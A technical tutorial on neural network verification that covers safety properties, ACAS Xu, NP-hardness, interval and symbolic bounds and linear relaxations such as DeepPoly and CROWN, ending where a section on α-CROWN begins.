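# Verifying neural network safety with symbolic bounds, abstraction refinement and gradient descent

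## Stating the property and seeing why it is hard to prove

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained neural network never produces a forbidden output on any input from a given set. The set is usually infinite, such as every slight alteration of a photograph or every position an approaching aircraft might occupy. Nobody can run the network on every input, so a verifier (a program that attempts such proofs) has to reason about the whole set at once. It computes limits on the values each part of the network can take, and narrows them when they are too loose to settle the question. Gradients, the slopes that engineers follow when they train a network, often guide the narrowing, and they also guide the search for an input that produces a forbidden output.

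### Networks, properties and margins

A feed-forward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation, z. An activation function then turns z into the value the neuron passes on. Most of this work uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. The output layer has no activation function, so its outputs are its pre-activations.

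Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use two ReLU neurons to compute the larger of two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1. A third neuron and a second output turn their network into a running example:

- h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(y − x), h3 = ReLU(y)
- first output = h1 + h2
- second output = h2 + 0.25·h1 − 0.25·h3 + 0.1

At x = 0.3 and y = 0.8, the pre-activations are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the outputs are 0.8 and 0.475. The first output always equals max(x, y), because the sum is x + (y − x) = y when y is larger, and h2 is 0 when x is larger, which leaves x.

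A safety property consists of a set of inputs and a constraint that the output must satisfy for every input in the set. For both properties of the running network, the set contains all x and y in [0,1]. Property A requires the first output to be at most 1, and property B requires the second output to be positive. Both are true, and with only three neurons a person can check them by cases. Property A holds because neither x nor y exceeds 1. Property B holds because the second output equals 0.75(y − x) + 0.1 when y is at least x and 0.25(x − y) + 0.1 otherwise, so it is never below 0.1.

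The output constraint can be reduced to a single number, the margin, which shows whether the property holds at a given input. For property B, the margin is the second output, and it must be positive. For property A, the margin is 1 minus the first output, and it can be positive or zero, because it reaches zero when x or y equals 1 and the property still holds there. A counterexample is an input in the set whose margin fails the test. Proving the property means showing that the smallest margin over the whole set passes.

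### Robust classifiers and aircraft that must turn

Much of the research concerns image classifiers and a property called local robustness. These networks give each class a score and choose the class with the highest score as the label. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally-robust at an input if every input that differs from it by at most δ in each coordinate receives the same label. For an image, the coordinates are the brightness values of the pixels. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) defines the margin as the score of the right class minus the highest score among the other classes.

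One example network has a single input x and two classes, and class 1 is the correct answer. Between −1 and 1, the margin (class 1's score minus class 0's) is exactly 1, so the network is robust there. Beyond 1, the margin becomes 4 − 3x. It reaches zero at x = 4/3, and at x = 2 class 0 scores 8 and class 1 scores 6. A robustness claim must therefore specify the region as well as the network, because enlarging the region can make a true claim false.

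Real instances are much larger. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest in which teams run their verifiers on shared problems. One of its image benchmarks uses networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Each input has 3,072 coordinates, and the correct class must score higher than 99 others.

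The other standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware, and explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

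Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In full, the input set is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed of at least 960 feet per second

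The output constraint is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The margin is its score minus the lowest of the other four. At these speeds the aircraft close the gap in under a second, so the rule is not demanding. Even so, it applies to only 42 of the 45 networks. The three exceptions cover a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" with 60 seconds or more of vertical separation, presumably because there is time to spare.

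### What testing can and cannot settle

Engineers had already tested ACAS Xu's logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, since a faulty region can lie between the tested points. In the one-input example, the property fails on the region from −1 to 1.34, but only for inputs above 4/3, which make up about 0.3% of the region. A tester who draws 100 random points will find no counterexample about three times in four, and will wrongly believe that the property holds. With thousands of inputs, the counterexamples can occupy a far smaller fraction of the region.

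Testing works very well for refuting a property, though, because one counterexample is enough and anyone can confirm it by running the network. Katz and colleagues checked whether a network, after a "weak left" advisory and with a large vertical separation, would always give "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" (their property 8). The verifier found an input that violated this property, confirming a discrepancy already known from simulations.

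A proof covers only the property as written, which may be the wrong one. A counterexample can also reveal this mistake. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

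Two words describe how far one can rely on a verifier. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property one way or the other. Neither is worth much alone: a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that flips a coin settles everything. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier in the 2025 competition, claim both for ReLU networks. Hjort and Rezine prove that their method is sound but cannot guarantee that it stops, so it is sound without being complete. SobolBox, another 2025 entrant, samples inputs and refines the extremes it finds, and its developer openly labels its "no counterexample" verdicts as unsound. (Rounding errors can undermine soundness even in a method that is sound on paper.)

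### Why exact checking is expensive

The property is hard to prove because the ReLU has a kink at zero. If we fix each neuron as active or inactive, the network reduces to one linear formula. Checking a property of that formula is a linear program (LP), which computers can solve quickly. An LP optimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints.

Some neurons never change state over the input set. In the running network, x and y are never negative, so h1 and h3 pass them on unchanged. Only the neuron that receives y − x can change state, because y − x can take either sign. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) calls such a neuron "unstable", while Hjort and Rezine call it "ambiguous". Each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible linear cases. Ten give 1,024 cases, and if all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

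Many of those combinations can never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter bound. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of linear pieces grows at most like n^(dL). For ACAS Xu, that is 50^30, or roughly 10^51, ignoring constant factors. This is far smaller than the previous count but still too large to help in practice.

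Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which is a reason to think that no method avoids this difficulty in general. A counterexample is quick to check once someone has it, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their argument starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can compute a clause, because 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. "Not a" is 1 − a. The network adds up the clauses, and a counterexample is an input for which the sum equals the number of clauses. Such an input exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

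The inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1, however, so the construction has to force each one to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a flaw in the original constraint, which required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a tiny ε. This was supposed to hold only near 0 and 1, but it also holds at x = ½, where both terms are zero. Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½ does work, because this is true only at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, where Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample can always be written down in reasonable space. They repaired both halves, so the theorem still holds.

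Restricting the network does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, although it becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. Froese and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about how long 3-SAT takes, going through the linear pieces one by one is essentially the best general method even for networks with few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that limiting the width of the layers cannot by itself make verification tractable.

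All of this concerns the worst case, and the networks people want to verify may be easier. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for LPs. It lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs have failed. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds often determined whether each remaining neuron was active or inactive. Property 3 held on all 42 networks, which took 52,080 splits and nearly eight hours of computing in total to prove. Property 1, which covers a much larger input set, took more than four and a half days for the 41 networks on which it was proved, and the verifier timed out on the other four.

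Those figures are from 2017. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property.

### Abstraction and the verifier's loop

Reluplex works on the exact network. It takes less computation to start with an abstraction, a simpler description that includes all of the network's behaviours and possibly others. If no behaviour in the abstraction violates the property, none in the real network does, and the property is proved. If a behaviour does violate it, that behaviour may be one the real network doesn't have, in which case it is called a spurious counterexample.

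Anderson and colleagues give an example with two inputs in [0,1] and two classes, A and B, where B should always win. Their abstraction first encloses the hidden values in a single symmetrical shape, which allows an output where both classes score 1.2, a tie that violates the property. The real network cannot produce this tie because both hidden neurons would need the value 2, which would require a first input of 2, outside the allowed range. Using a separate shape for each of the unstable neuron's two states removes the tie and proves the property.

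That step refines the abstraction by removing behaviours that the real network does not have. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) repeats this step systematically. The verifier checks the abstraction and tries any counterexample on the real network. If the counterexample is genuine, the verifier stops; otherwise, it refines the abstraction and checks again. Pulina and Tacchella applied this idea to neural networks in 2010, but only to networks with at most 20 hidden neurons, according to Katz and colleagues. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, still describe abstraction refinement as a common way to limit the computation required.

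The abstraction can itself be a network. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) it is a smaller one, made by merging neurons in such a way that its output is never below the original's. There is a balance to strike, since a coarse abstraction is quick to check but, as *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) warns, can bring plenty of spurious counterexamples and so more rounds of refinement. More often the abstraction consists of bounds on the neurons, and the verifier's loop then looks like this:

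1. Bound every neuron, and through them the margin, over the current input set.
2. Check whether the lowest possible margin passes; if it does, this part is proved.
3. Tighten the bounds if it does not, and check again.
4. Search for a real input whose margin fails, and stop if one turns up.
5. Split what remains into smaller problems.
6. Repeat on each of them until all are proved, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

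Tools differ in whether they search or compute bounds first. Anderson and colleagues' tool searches first, then uses the point where the search ended to choose both the abstraction and where to split. Hjort and Rezine's tool computes bounds first, then tries a single input, by default the midpoint of the current region.

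## Bounding every neuron

The first step of the verifier's loop computes an interval bound for each neuron, which is a pair of numbers that the neuron's value must lie between for every input in the set. The bounds on the outputs give the lowest possible margin. The bounds on the hidden neurons show which neurons are unstable, and most methods need them to bound later layers.

### Interval arithmetic

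The cheapest method works forward from the inputs and carries nothing but intervals. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, where they use such bounds to explain a network's predictions, give a rule for each kind of layer. For the weighted sums that produce the pre-activations (an affine layer), the bounds are:

- lower bound = bias + (positive weights × lower bounds) + (negative weights × upper bounds)
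- upper bound = bias + (positive weights × upper bounds) + (negative weights × lower bounds)

A negative weight swaps the ends of the interval because the largest input then gives the smallest result. The ReLU never decreases, so it turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the running example, the pre-activations x, y − x and y lie in [0, 1], [−1, 1] and [0, 1]. After the ReLU, all three hidden values lie in [0, 1]. The first output, h1 + h2, then lies in [0, 2], and the second, h2 + 0.25·h1 − 0.25·h3 + 0.1, lies in [−0.15, 1.35]. The outputs' true ranges are [0, 1] and [0.1, 0.85], so these bounds are correct but too loose to prove property A (first output at most 1) or property B (second output positive).

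Much of the looseness in interval arithmetic comes from the dependency problem, which is that the method treats each appearance of a value as if it could vary independently of the others. For example, (h1 + h3) − h1 equals h3. Interval arithmetic puts the sum in brackets in [0, 2], then subtracts h1, which lies in [0, 1], to get [−1, 2]. To reach −1, h1 would have to be 0 inside the brackets and 1 outside them. If we instead write h1 as x and h3 as y, the x terms cancel and leave y, which lies in [0, 1].

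All the neurons in a layer draw on the same previous values, so a network offers endless opportunities for this mistake.

### Symbolic bounds

A verifier can avoid some of the loss by using symbolic bounds, which are linear expressions in the network's inputs that lie below or above a neuron's value. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that keeps one lower and one upper expression for each neuron. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes storing these expressions in two matrices per layer, where each neuron's row holds a constant and a coefficient for every input.

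Turning an expression back into numbers is easy when each input has its own range. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. The lowest value is the expression's value at the centre of the input set minus, for each input, the absolute value of its coefficient times half the width of its range. Adding these terms instead gives the highest value. For y − x, the centre value is 0 and the two terms are 0.5 each, so the range is [−1, 1].

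Affine layers lose no precision as long as the symbolic expressions are exact. Yang, Liu and colleagues give an example in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) with two inputs, p in [4, 6] and q in [3, 4]. Two ReLU neurons receive 2p + 3q and p − q, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. Neither pre-activation is ever negative, so the ReLUs pass both on unchanged. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of [14, 24], whereas the symbolic expressions combine into p + 4q, which lies in [16, 22].

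The difficulty starts with an unstable neuron, whose output no single linear expression can describe. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, summarise what ReluVal does with a neuron whose pre-activation lies in [l, u]:

- if l is at least 0, it keeps the expressions
- if u is at most 0, it replaces them with 0
- if the interval includes both signs, it replaces the lower expression with the constant 0 and the upper one with the constant u

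Constant bounds don't show how a neuron depends on the inputs. In the running network, h1 and h3 keep their expressions x and y, but h2 is only known to lie between 0 and 1. The first output is then at most x + 1, which can reach 2, and the second is at least 0.25(x − y) + 0.1, which can fall to −0.15. Both match the interval bounds. When x = 1, the real h2 must be 0 because y cannot exceed x, but the constant bounds still allow it to be 1.

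Yang and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by giving the output of each unstable neuron a fresh symbol, s, with its own range. If q in their example lies in [4.5, 5], then p − q lies in [−1, 1.5] and the output becomes 2p + 3q − s, with s in [0, 1.5], which gives the bound [20, 27]. Later layers can still cancel s. In the running network, (h1 + h2) − h2 becomes x + s − s = x, whereas ReluVal's constants allow anything from x − 1 to x + 1. But s is still not linked to the inputs, so the first output's bound remains 2.

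### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

A linear relaxation keeps that connection by enclosing the activation function between two straight lines over the neuron's interval. For an unstable ReLU, l is negative and u is positive. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is u/(u − l), and its equation is

upper line = u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU's graph only ever bends upwards, so a line between two of its points never falls below it. On the other side, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works:

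lower line = αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) show that αz is a sound lower bound on the ReLU for every relaxation slope α from 0 to 1. When z is negative, αz is at most 0, and when z is positive, αz is at most z, so αz never exceeds the ReLU's value.

The tightest shape with straight sides is a triangle, bounded by the upper line and two lower lines, 0 and z. Wang and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Ehlers, who gave all three constraints to a linear-program solver. DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built, allows only one lower line per neuron because with two, a later neuron that takes p earlier neurons with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds.

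The verifier has to pick a slope, and the early tools used two different rules. Neurify, the successor to ReluVal that Wang and colleagues describe, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with α = u/(u − l). This minimises the largest gap between the lower line and the ReLU. The gap is α|l| at the left end and (1 − α)u at the right end. Raising α widens the first and shrinks the second, so the largest gap is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at α = u/(u − l). The two lines are then −lu/(u − l) apart everywhere, which is less than the gap of u that ReluVal's constants leave. For y − x, the distance is 0.5 instead of 1.

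DeepPoly chooses the slope α that minimises the area between the lines. That area is (u − l)/2 × (u − α(u + l)), which is linear in α, so it is smallest at one end of α's range. The best slope is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 if it is smaller. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses the same rule in its method, CROWN.

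The rules can give very different lines. Over the interval [−1, 3], the parallel line has a slope of 0.75, a largest gap of 0.75 and an area of 3. The 0-or-1 rule gives a slope of 1, which reduces the area to 2 but increases the largest gap to 1, at the left end.

Both rules were a large improvement over constant bounds when they appeared. Wang and colleagues report that Neurify's lines removed on average 59.64% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. One reason is that early errors grow as they pass through later layers, so slightly tighter bounds in the first layer can make the output bounds much tighter.

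Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules more directly, using Fast-Lin, an earlier method with parallel lines, as the baseline. For each image, they searched for the largest change that they could prove would not make the network switch to a randomly chosen wrong class. They averaged the results over 100 images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The 0-or-1 rule certified changes 19–21% larger on a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons trained on handwritten digits, and 26% larger on one with seven such layers trained on colour photographs. It took about twice as long on the larger network and slightly more than that on the smaller one. Although the 0-or-1 rule did better on average, it can do much worse on a particular property.

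### First bounds on the running network

The running network shows how. Its only unstable neuron has the pre-activation y − x, with l = −1 and u = 1. The relaxation gives

α(y − x) ≤ h2 ≤ (y − x + 1)/2,

while h1 = x and h3 = y remain exact. For an upper bound on the first output, we replace h2 with its upper line: x + (y − x + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2. Its highest value is 3/2, as Hjort and Rezine also found for their two-neuron version. This is better than 2, but property A needs 1. The bound reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, where the real output is 1, so this is a spurious counterexample.

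For a lower bound on the second output, h2 has a positive weight, so we use its lower line. The result depends on α:

- With α = 0, the bound is 0.25(x − y) + 0.1, which falls to −0.15 at x = 0 and y = 1.
- With α = 1/2, it is 0.25(y − x) + 0.1, which falls to −0.15 at x = 1 and y = 0.
- With α = 1, it is 0.75(y − x) + 0.1, which falls to −0.65 at x = 1 and y = 0.

| Method | Highest first output | Lowest second output |
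|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | −0.15 |
| ReluVal's constants | 2 | −0.15 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | 3/2 | −0.15 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1/2 (parallel) | 3/2 | −0.15 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 3/2 | −0.65 |
| True value | 1 | 0.1 |

Since u and |l| are equal here, all slopes leave the same area, and the 0-or-1 rule has to break a tie. DeepPoly picks 0 and CROWN picks 1, so the same rule gives −0.15 in DeepPoly and −0.65 in CROWN for the same neuron. CROWN's bound is worse than the one from plain intervals, which a tool can avoid by also computing the interval bound and keeping the tighter of the two. The area depends only on the neuron's own interval, not on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, and here the terms 0.25·h1 and −0.25·h3 also depend on x and y.

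The upper line bounds the second output above by 0.25(y − x) + 0.6, whose maximum, 0.85, is the output's true maximum. But property B concerns the lower bound, and it remains unproved under all three slopes. Verifiers can also use gradient ascent to adjust α to suit the property.

### Forward propagation and back-substitution

The order in which the lines are combined matters only when a network has more than one hidden layer. ReluVal and Neurify use forward propagation, which writes each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs before moving to the next layer. To compute a lower bound, it uses the previous neuron's lower expression if the weight is positive and its upper expression if the weight is negative. Beyond the first layer, a neuron's lower and upper expressions usually differ, so Neurify computes a separate range for each expression and uses it to draw that expression's line.

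Back-substitution starts at the neuron whose bound we want. It writes that neuron in terms of the layer before it, replaces those neurons with their lines, and continues until only inputs remain. The worked example that Singh and colleagues give for DeepPoly shows the advantage. In slightly different notation, two inputs p and q lie in [−1, 1], and the network computes

- a = ReLU(p + q) and b = ReLU(p − q)
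- c = ReLU(a + b) and d = ReLU(a − b)
- first output = c + d + 1, second output = d

Both p + q and p − q lie in [−2, 2], so DeepPoly bounds a between 0 and 0.5(p + q) + 1, and b between 0 and 0.5(p − q) + 1. Adding the separate intervals gives an upper bound of 4 for a + b, while adding the upper lines gives p + 2, which is at most 3. The neuron c is stable because a + b is never negative, and d is at most 0.5(a − b) + 1.

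To bound the first output from above, back-substitution writes it in terms of a and b: (a + b) + 0.5(a − b) + 2 = 1.5a + 0.5b + 2. Both coefficients are positive, so it then replaces both neurons with their upper lines. This gives p + 0.5q + 4, which has a maximum of 5.5.

Forward propagation has already chosen its lines for b by this point. It used the upper line to bound a + b and the lower line to bound a − b, where b has a negative weight. With the same lines, it gives an upper bound of 1.25p + 0.25q + 4.5, which can reach 6, while the true maximum is 5. Back-substitution is tighter because it combines the two coefficients of b (1 and −0.5) before choosing a line.

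The same cancellation can prove a property. Suppose the first output must always exceed the second. Their separate bounds do not prove this, because they allow the first to be as low as 1 and the second as high as 2. But if the verifier treats the difference between the outputs as one more neuron, d cancels and leaves c + 1, which is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues do this by subtracting the weights of the two outputs before they compute any bounds. This adds almost no computation, and it also helps forward propagation.

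Back-substitution takes more computation overall. For a network with m layers of n neurons and d inputs, forward propagation multiplies an n-by-n weight matrix by an n-by-d matrix of coefficients in each layer, which takes on the order of m·n²·d multiplications in total. Back-substitution has to run separately for every layer, because it needs l and u before it can draw a neuron's lines. Bounding one layer takes up to m matrix products of order n³, so bounding all of them takes on the order of m²n³ multiplications, the figure that Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. For an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this is roughly 4.5 million multiplications, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Image networks require substantially more computation, although in 2018 CROWN could handle more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

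DeepPoly can save time by stopping the substitution at an intermediate layer and using the stored intervals there, or by substituting all the way back for only some of the neurons. The neurons in a layer do not depend on one another, so graphics processors can also bound them in parallel. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, a parallel version that is as precise as DeepPoly and faster on most networks.

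Bounding every neuron becomes slow again when a verifier splits the problem into many subproblems. Zhou and colleagues report that existing implementations compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the start, and afterwards work mainly on the final layer. Their example is a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. A fresh pass through the network can take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for re-evaluating the stored expressions over a smaller input set. However, the re-evaluated bounds are looser, because the stored lines still reflect the wider intervals of the original problem.

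### One equation and a matrix of errors

Keeping two expressions per neuron is unnecessary if the lines are parallel, since they differ only by a constant. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio describe a method that keeps one, used by their verifier VeriNet and a later version of Neurify. Each neuron k has an equation, q_k, which gives its pre-activation if every earlier neuron is on its lower line. For each neuron k and earlier neuron h, a matrix E stores the largest amount by which q_k would change if h were on its upper line instead.

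VeriNet processes each layer as follows:

1. It adds the negative errors in row k to q_k to get the lower symbolic bound, and the positive errors to get the upper one. The extremes of these bounds over the input set are l and u.
2. It chooses a lower line, az + b, and an upper line over [l, u]. For an unstable ReLU, both have slope u/(u − l).
3. It replaces q_k with a·q_k + b and multiplies the old errors in row k by a. It then adds a column for neuron k itself, containing the largest gap between the neuron's two lines in row k and zeros elsewhere. For an unstable ReLU, the gap is −lu/(u − l).
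4. It multiplies the equations and the error matrix by the next layer's weights, and adds the biases to the equations.

In the running network, the equation for h2's pre-activation is y − x, with no errors yet and with l = −1 and u = 1. The ReLU halves the equation to (y − x)/2 and adds an error of 1/2. The equation for the first output is therefore x + (y − x)/2 = (x + y)/2, with an error of 1/2 and bounds of 0 and 3/2. The equation for the second is 0.25(y − x) + 0.1, also with an error of 1/2, and its bounds are −0.15 and 0.85. These bounds match the parallel-line results above.

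The matrix is most useful for comparing outputs, because it records where each error came from. Suppose we want the lowest value of the first output minus the second. If we subtract the second's upper bound from the first's lower bound, the result is 0.75x + 0.25y − 0.6, which can be as low as −0.6. But both errors come from h2, which enters both outputs with weight 1. If we subtract the errors before adding them up, they cancel and leave 0.75x + 0.25y − 0.1, whose minimum of −0.1 is the true value. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that this subtraction is sound and use it for their robustness checks.

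The number of columns grows with each layer. If every neuron were unstable, multiplying the matrix by the weights would take about as many operations as back-substitution, on the order of m²n³. However, a stable neuron adds only a column of zeros, which an implementation can leave out.

These errors are closely related to zonotopes, shapes that researchers used to analyse ordinary programs before applying them to networks. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, each with a fixed range. If the symbols e1, e2 and e3 all lie in [−1, 1], we can write x as 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and y as 0.5 + 0.5·e2. The parallel lines around h2 introduce the third symbol, e3, and the first output becomes 0.75 + 0.25·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3. Its range is [0, 3/2], as before. A single new symbol describes a band with parallel edges, so these zonotopes cannot represent lower lines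 with slope 0 or 1, as Singh and colleagues point out in their work on DeepPoly. The same group had used zonotopes in an earlier verifier, DeepZ, which they designed to handle ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks and to remain sound despite rounding errors (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*). They report a verification accuracy of 97% and an average time of 133 seconds on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, where each input could change by up to 0.1.

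### Lines for sigmoid and tanh

Some networks use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Both curve upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Neither has any straight pieces, so no neuron is stable in the way a ReLU neuron can be, and every neuron needs a relaxation.

Henriksen and Lomuscio call an upper line optimal if it leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve. They prove that there are three cases:

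1. The chord, which joins the two ends of the curve, is optimal whenever it stays above the curve. This happens exactly when the chord's slope is no greater than the curve's slope at u. For tanh on [−2, 0.5], the slopes are 0.57 and 0.79, so the chord works.
2. If the chord fails, the tangent at the midpoint of the interval is optimal, provided that it is not below the curve at l. For tanh on [−0.5, 2], this is the tangent at 0.75.
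3. If both fail, the optimal line is the tangent that passes through the left end of the curve. This is the case for tanh on [−1, 1], where the tangent touches the curve at about 0.458.

The midpoint appears because the area under a straight line equals the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint. Any valid upper line must be at least as high as the curve there, and the tangent at the midpoint is exactly as high, so it leaves the least area beneath it. The lower lines follow by symmetry.

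No formula gives the point of contact in the third case, so VeriNet approximates it iteratively. It starts at u, computes the slope of the line from the left end to the current point, and moves to the positive point where the curve has that slope. For tanh on [−1, 1], the sequence runs 1, 0.534, 0.460, 0.458. Every point in the sequence gives a valid upper line, so the procedure can stop early without making the verifier unsound. This is useful because the verifier may repeat the calculation for thousands of neurons.

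DeepPoly uses a cruder rule when the interval includes both signs. Its upper line passes through the right end of the curve and has the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. On [−1, 1], this leaves an area of about 0.68 between line and curve, compared with 0.11 for VeriNet's tangent. For such intervals, CROWN comes closer to the optimum by using the tangent through the left end, or the chord if that tangent would touch the curve beyond u. Zhang and colleagues found that smooth activations took only about 20% more time than ReLU.

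### How much symbolic propagation helped in practice

Yang and colleagues measured how much fresh symbols improve intervals and zonotopes. They trained seven fully connected networks and one convolutional network on images of handwritten digits. In their robustness tests, any pixel of brightness at least 1 − δ could brighten, up to the maximum of 1, while the others stayed fixed. For comparison, they ran Planet, Ehlers's slower verifier.

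On the smallest network, at δ = 0.6, plain intervals put one output between −24.63 and 17.80. Zonotopes narrowed this to between −13.10 and 5.53, intervals with symbols to between −6.77 and −0.50, and Planet to between −5.68 and −2.12. On the largest fully connected network, with 1,800 hidden neurons, Planet timed out after an hour. Neither plain intervals nor plain zonotopes could prove robustness even at δ = 0.1, the smallest value tested, whereas intervals with symbols succeeded up to δ = 0.3. Intervals with symbols took about 11 minutes, compared with 28 for zonotopes. Each comparison used a single image, so the differences between methods are more informative than the exact values.

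Adding symbols to zonotopes made no further difference on the fully connected networks. Yang and colleagues prove that this always holds for their zonotopes, and that intervals with symbols are at least as precise as zonotopes without them. The proof assumes that a zonotope loses all relations between unstable neurons, so it does not cover zonotopes with parallel lines. On the running network, these bound the first output by 3/2, while intervals with symbols only give a bound of 2. On the convolutional network, zonotopes did help, because they give tighter bounds for max pooling layers, which output the largest of several values. For example, if two values are 2 + e1 + e2 and 2 + e1 − e2, with both symbols in [−1, 1], their maximum is at least 1, but intervals only show that it is at least 0.

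Better bounds also helped Reluplex, which does not need to split stable neurons. Yang and colleagues gave it their bounds and had it check the robustness of an ACAS Xu network around five inputs, with five values of δ for each. The total time fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41, and computing the bounds took less than a second per problem. Two short runs became slightly slower. In one of the 25 cases the verdict changed, with Reluplex reporting a counterexample without the bounds and none with them. Sound bounds should never change a verdict, so at least one run must have been wrong. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they note elsewhere that Reluplex had produced false results because of rounding errors.

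The number of neurons that each method could prove stable shows where the benefit runs out. For one image, the counts were:

| Method | 300 neurons, δ = 0.1 | 300 neurons, δ = 0.6 | 1,200 neurons, δ = 0.1 | 1,200 neurons, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 250 | 105 | 472 | 181 |
| Zonotopes | 294 | 130 | 782 | 195 |
| Intervals with symbols | 295 | 182 | 1,176 | 250 |
| Planet | 296 | 254 | 1,189 | 772 |

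At δ = 0.1, symbolic bounds prove nearly every neuron stable, even in the larger network. At δ = 0.6, they leave 950 of that network's 1,200 neurons undecided, although at least 522 of those are stable, since Planet proved them so. Once a few early neurons become unstable, their symbols no longer relate their outputs to the inputs, so the intervals in the next layer widen and more neurons become unstable. Current verifiers instead use linear relaxations, which slow this process without stopping it.

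## Tightening the bounds by gradient ascent

None of the three slopes tried so far proves property B on the running network. But every slope between 0 and 1 gives valid bounds, so a verifier can try any number of them and keep the best result.

Gradient ascent tightens the lower bound efficiently by treating it as a function of the slopes and moving them in the direction that raises it. If the ascent stops early or takes a bad step, the bound is looser than it could have been but still sound.

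The slopes must stay between 0 and 1, because any other line through the origin rises above the ReLU on one side of zero. For the absolute value activation |z|, Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, allow any slope from −1 to 1.

### α-CROWN step by step

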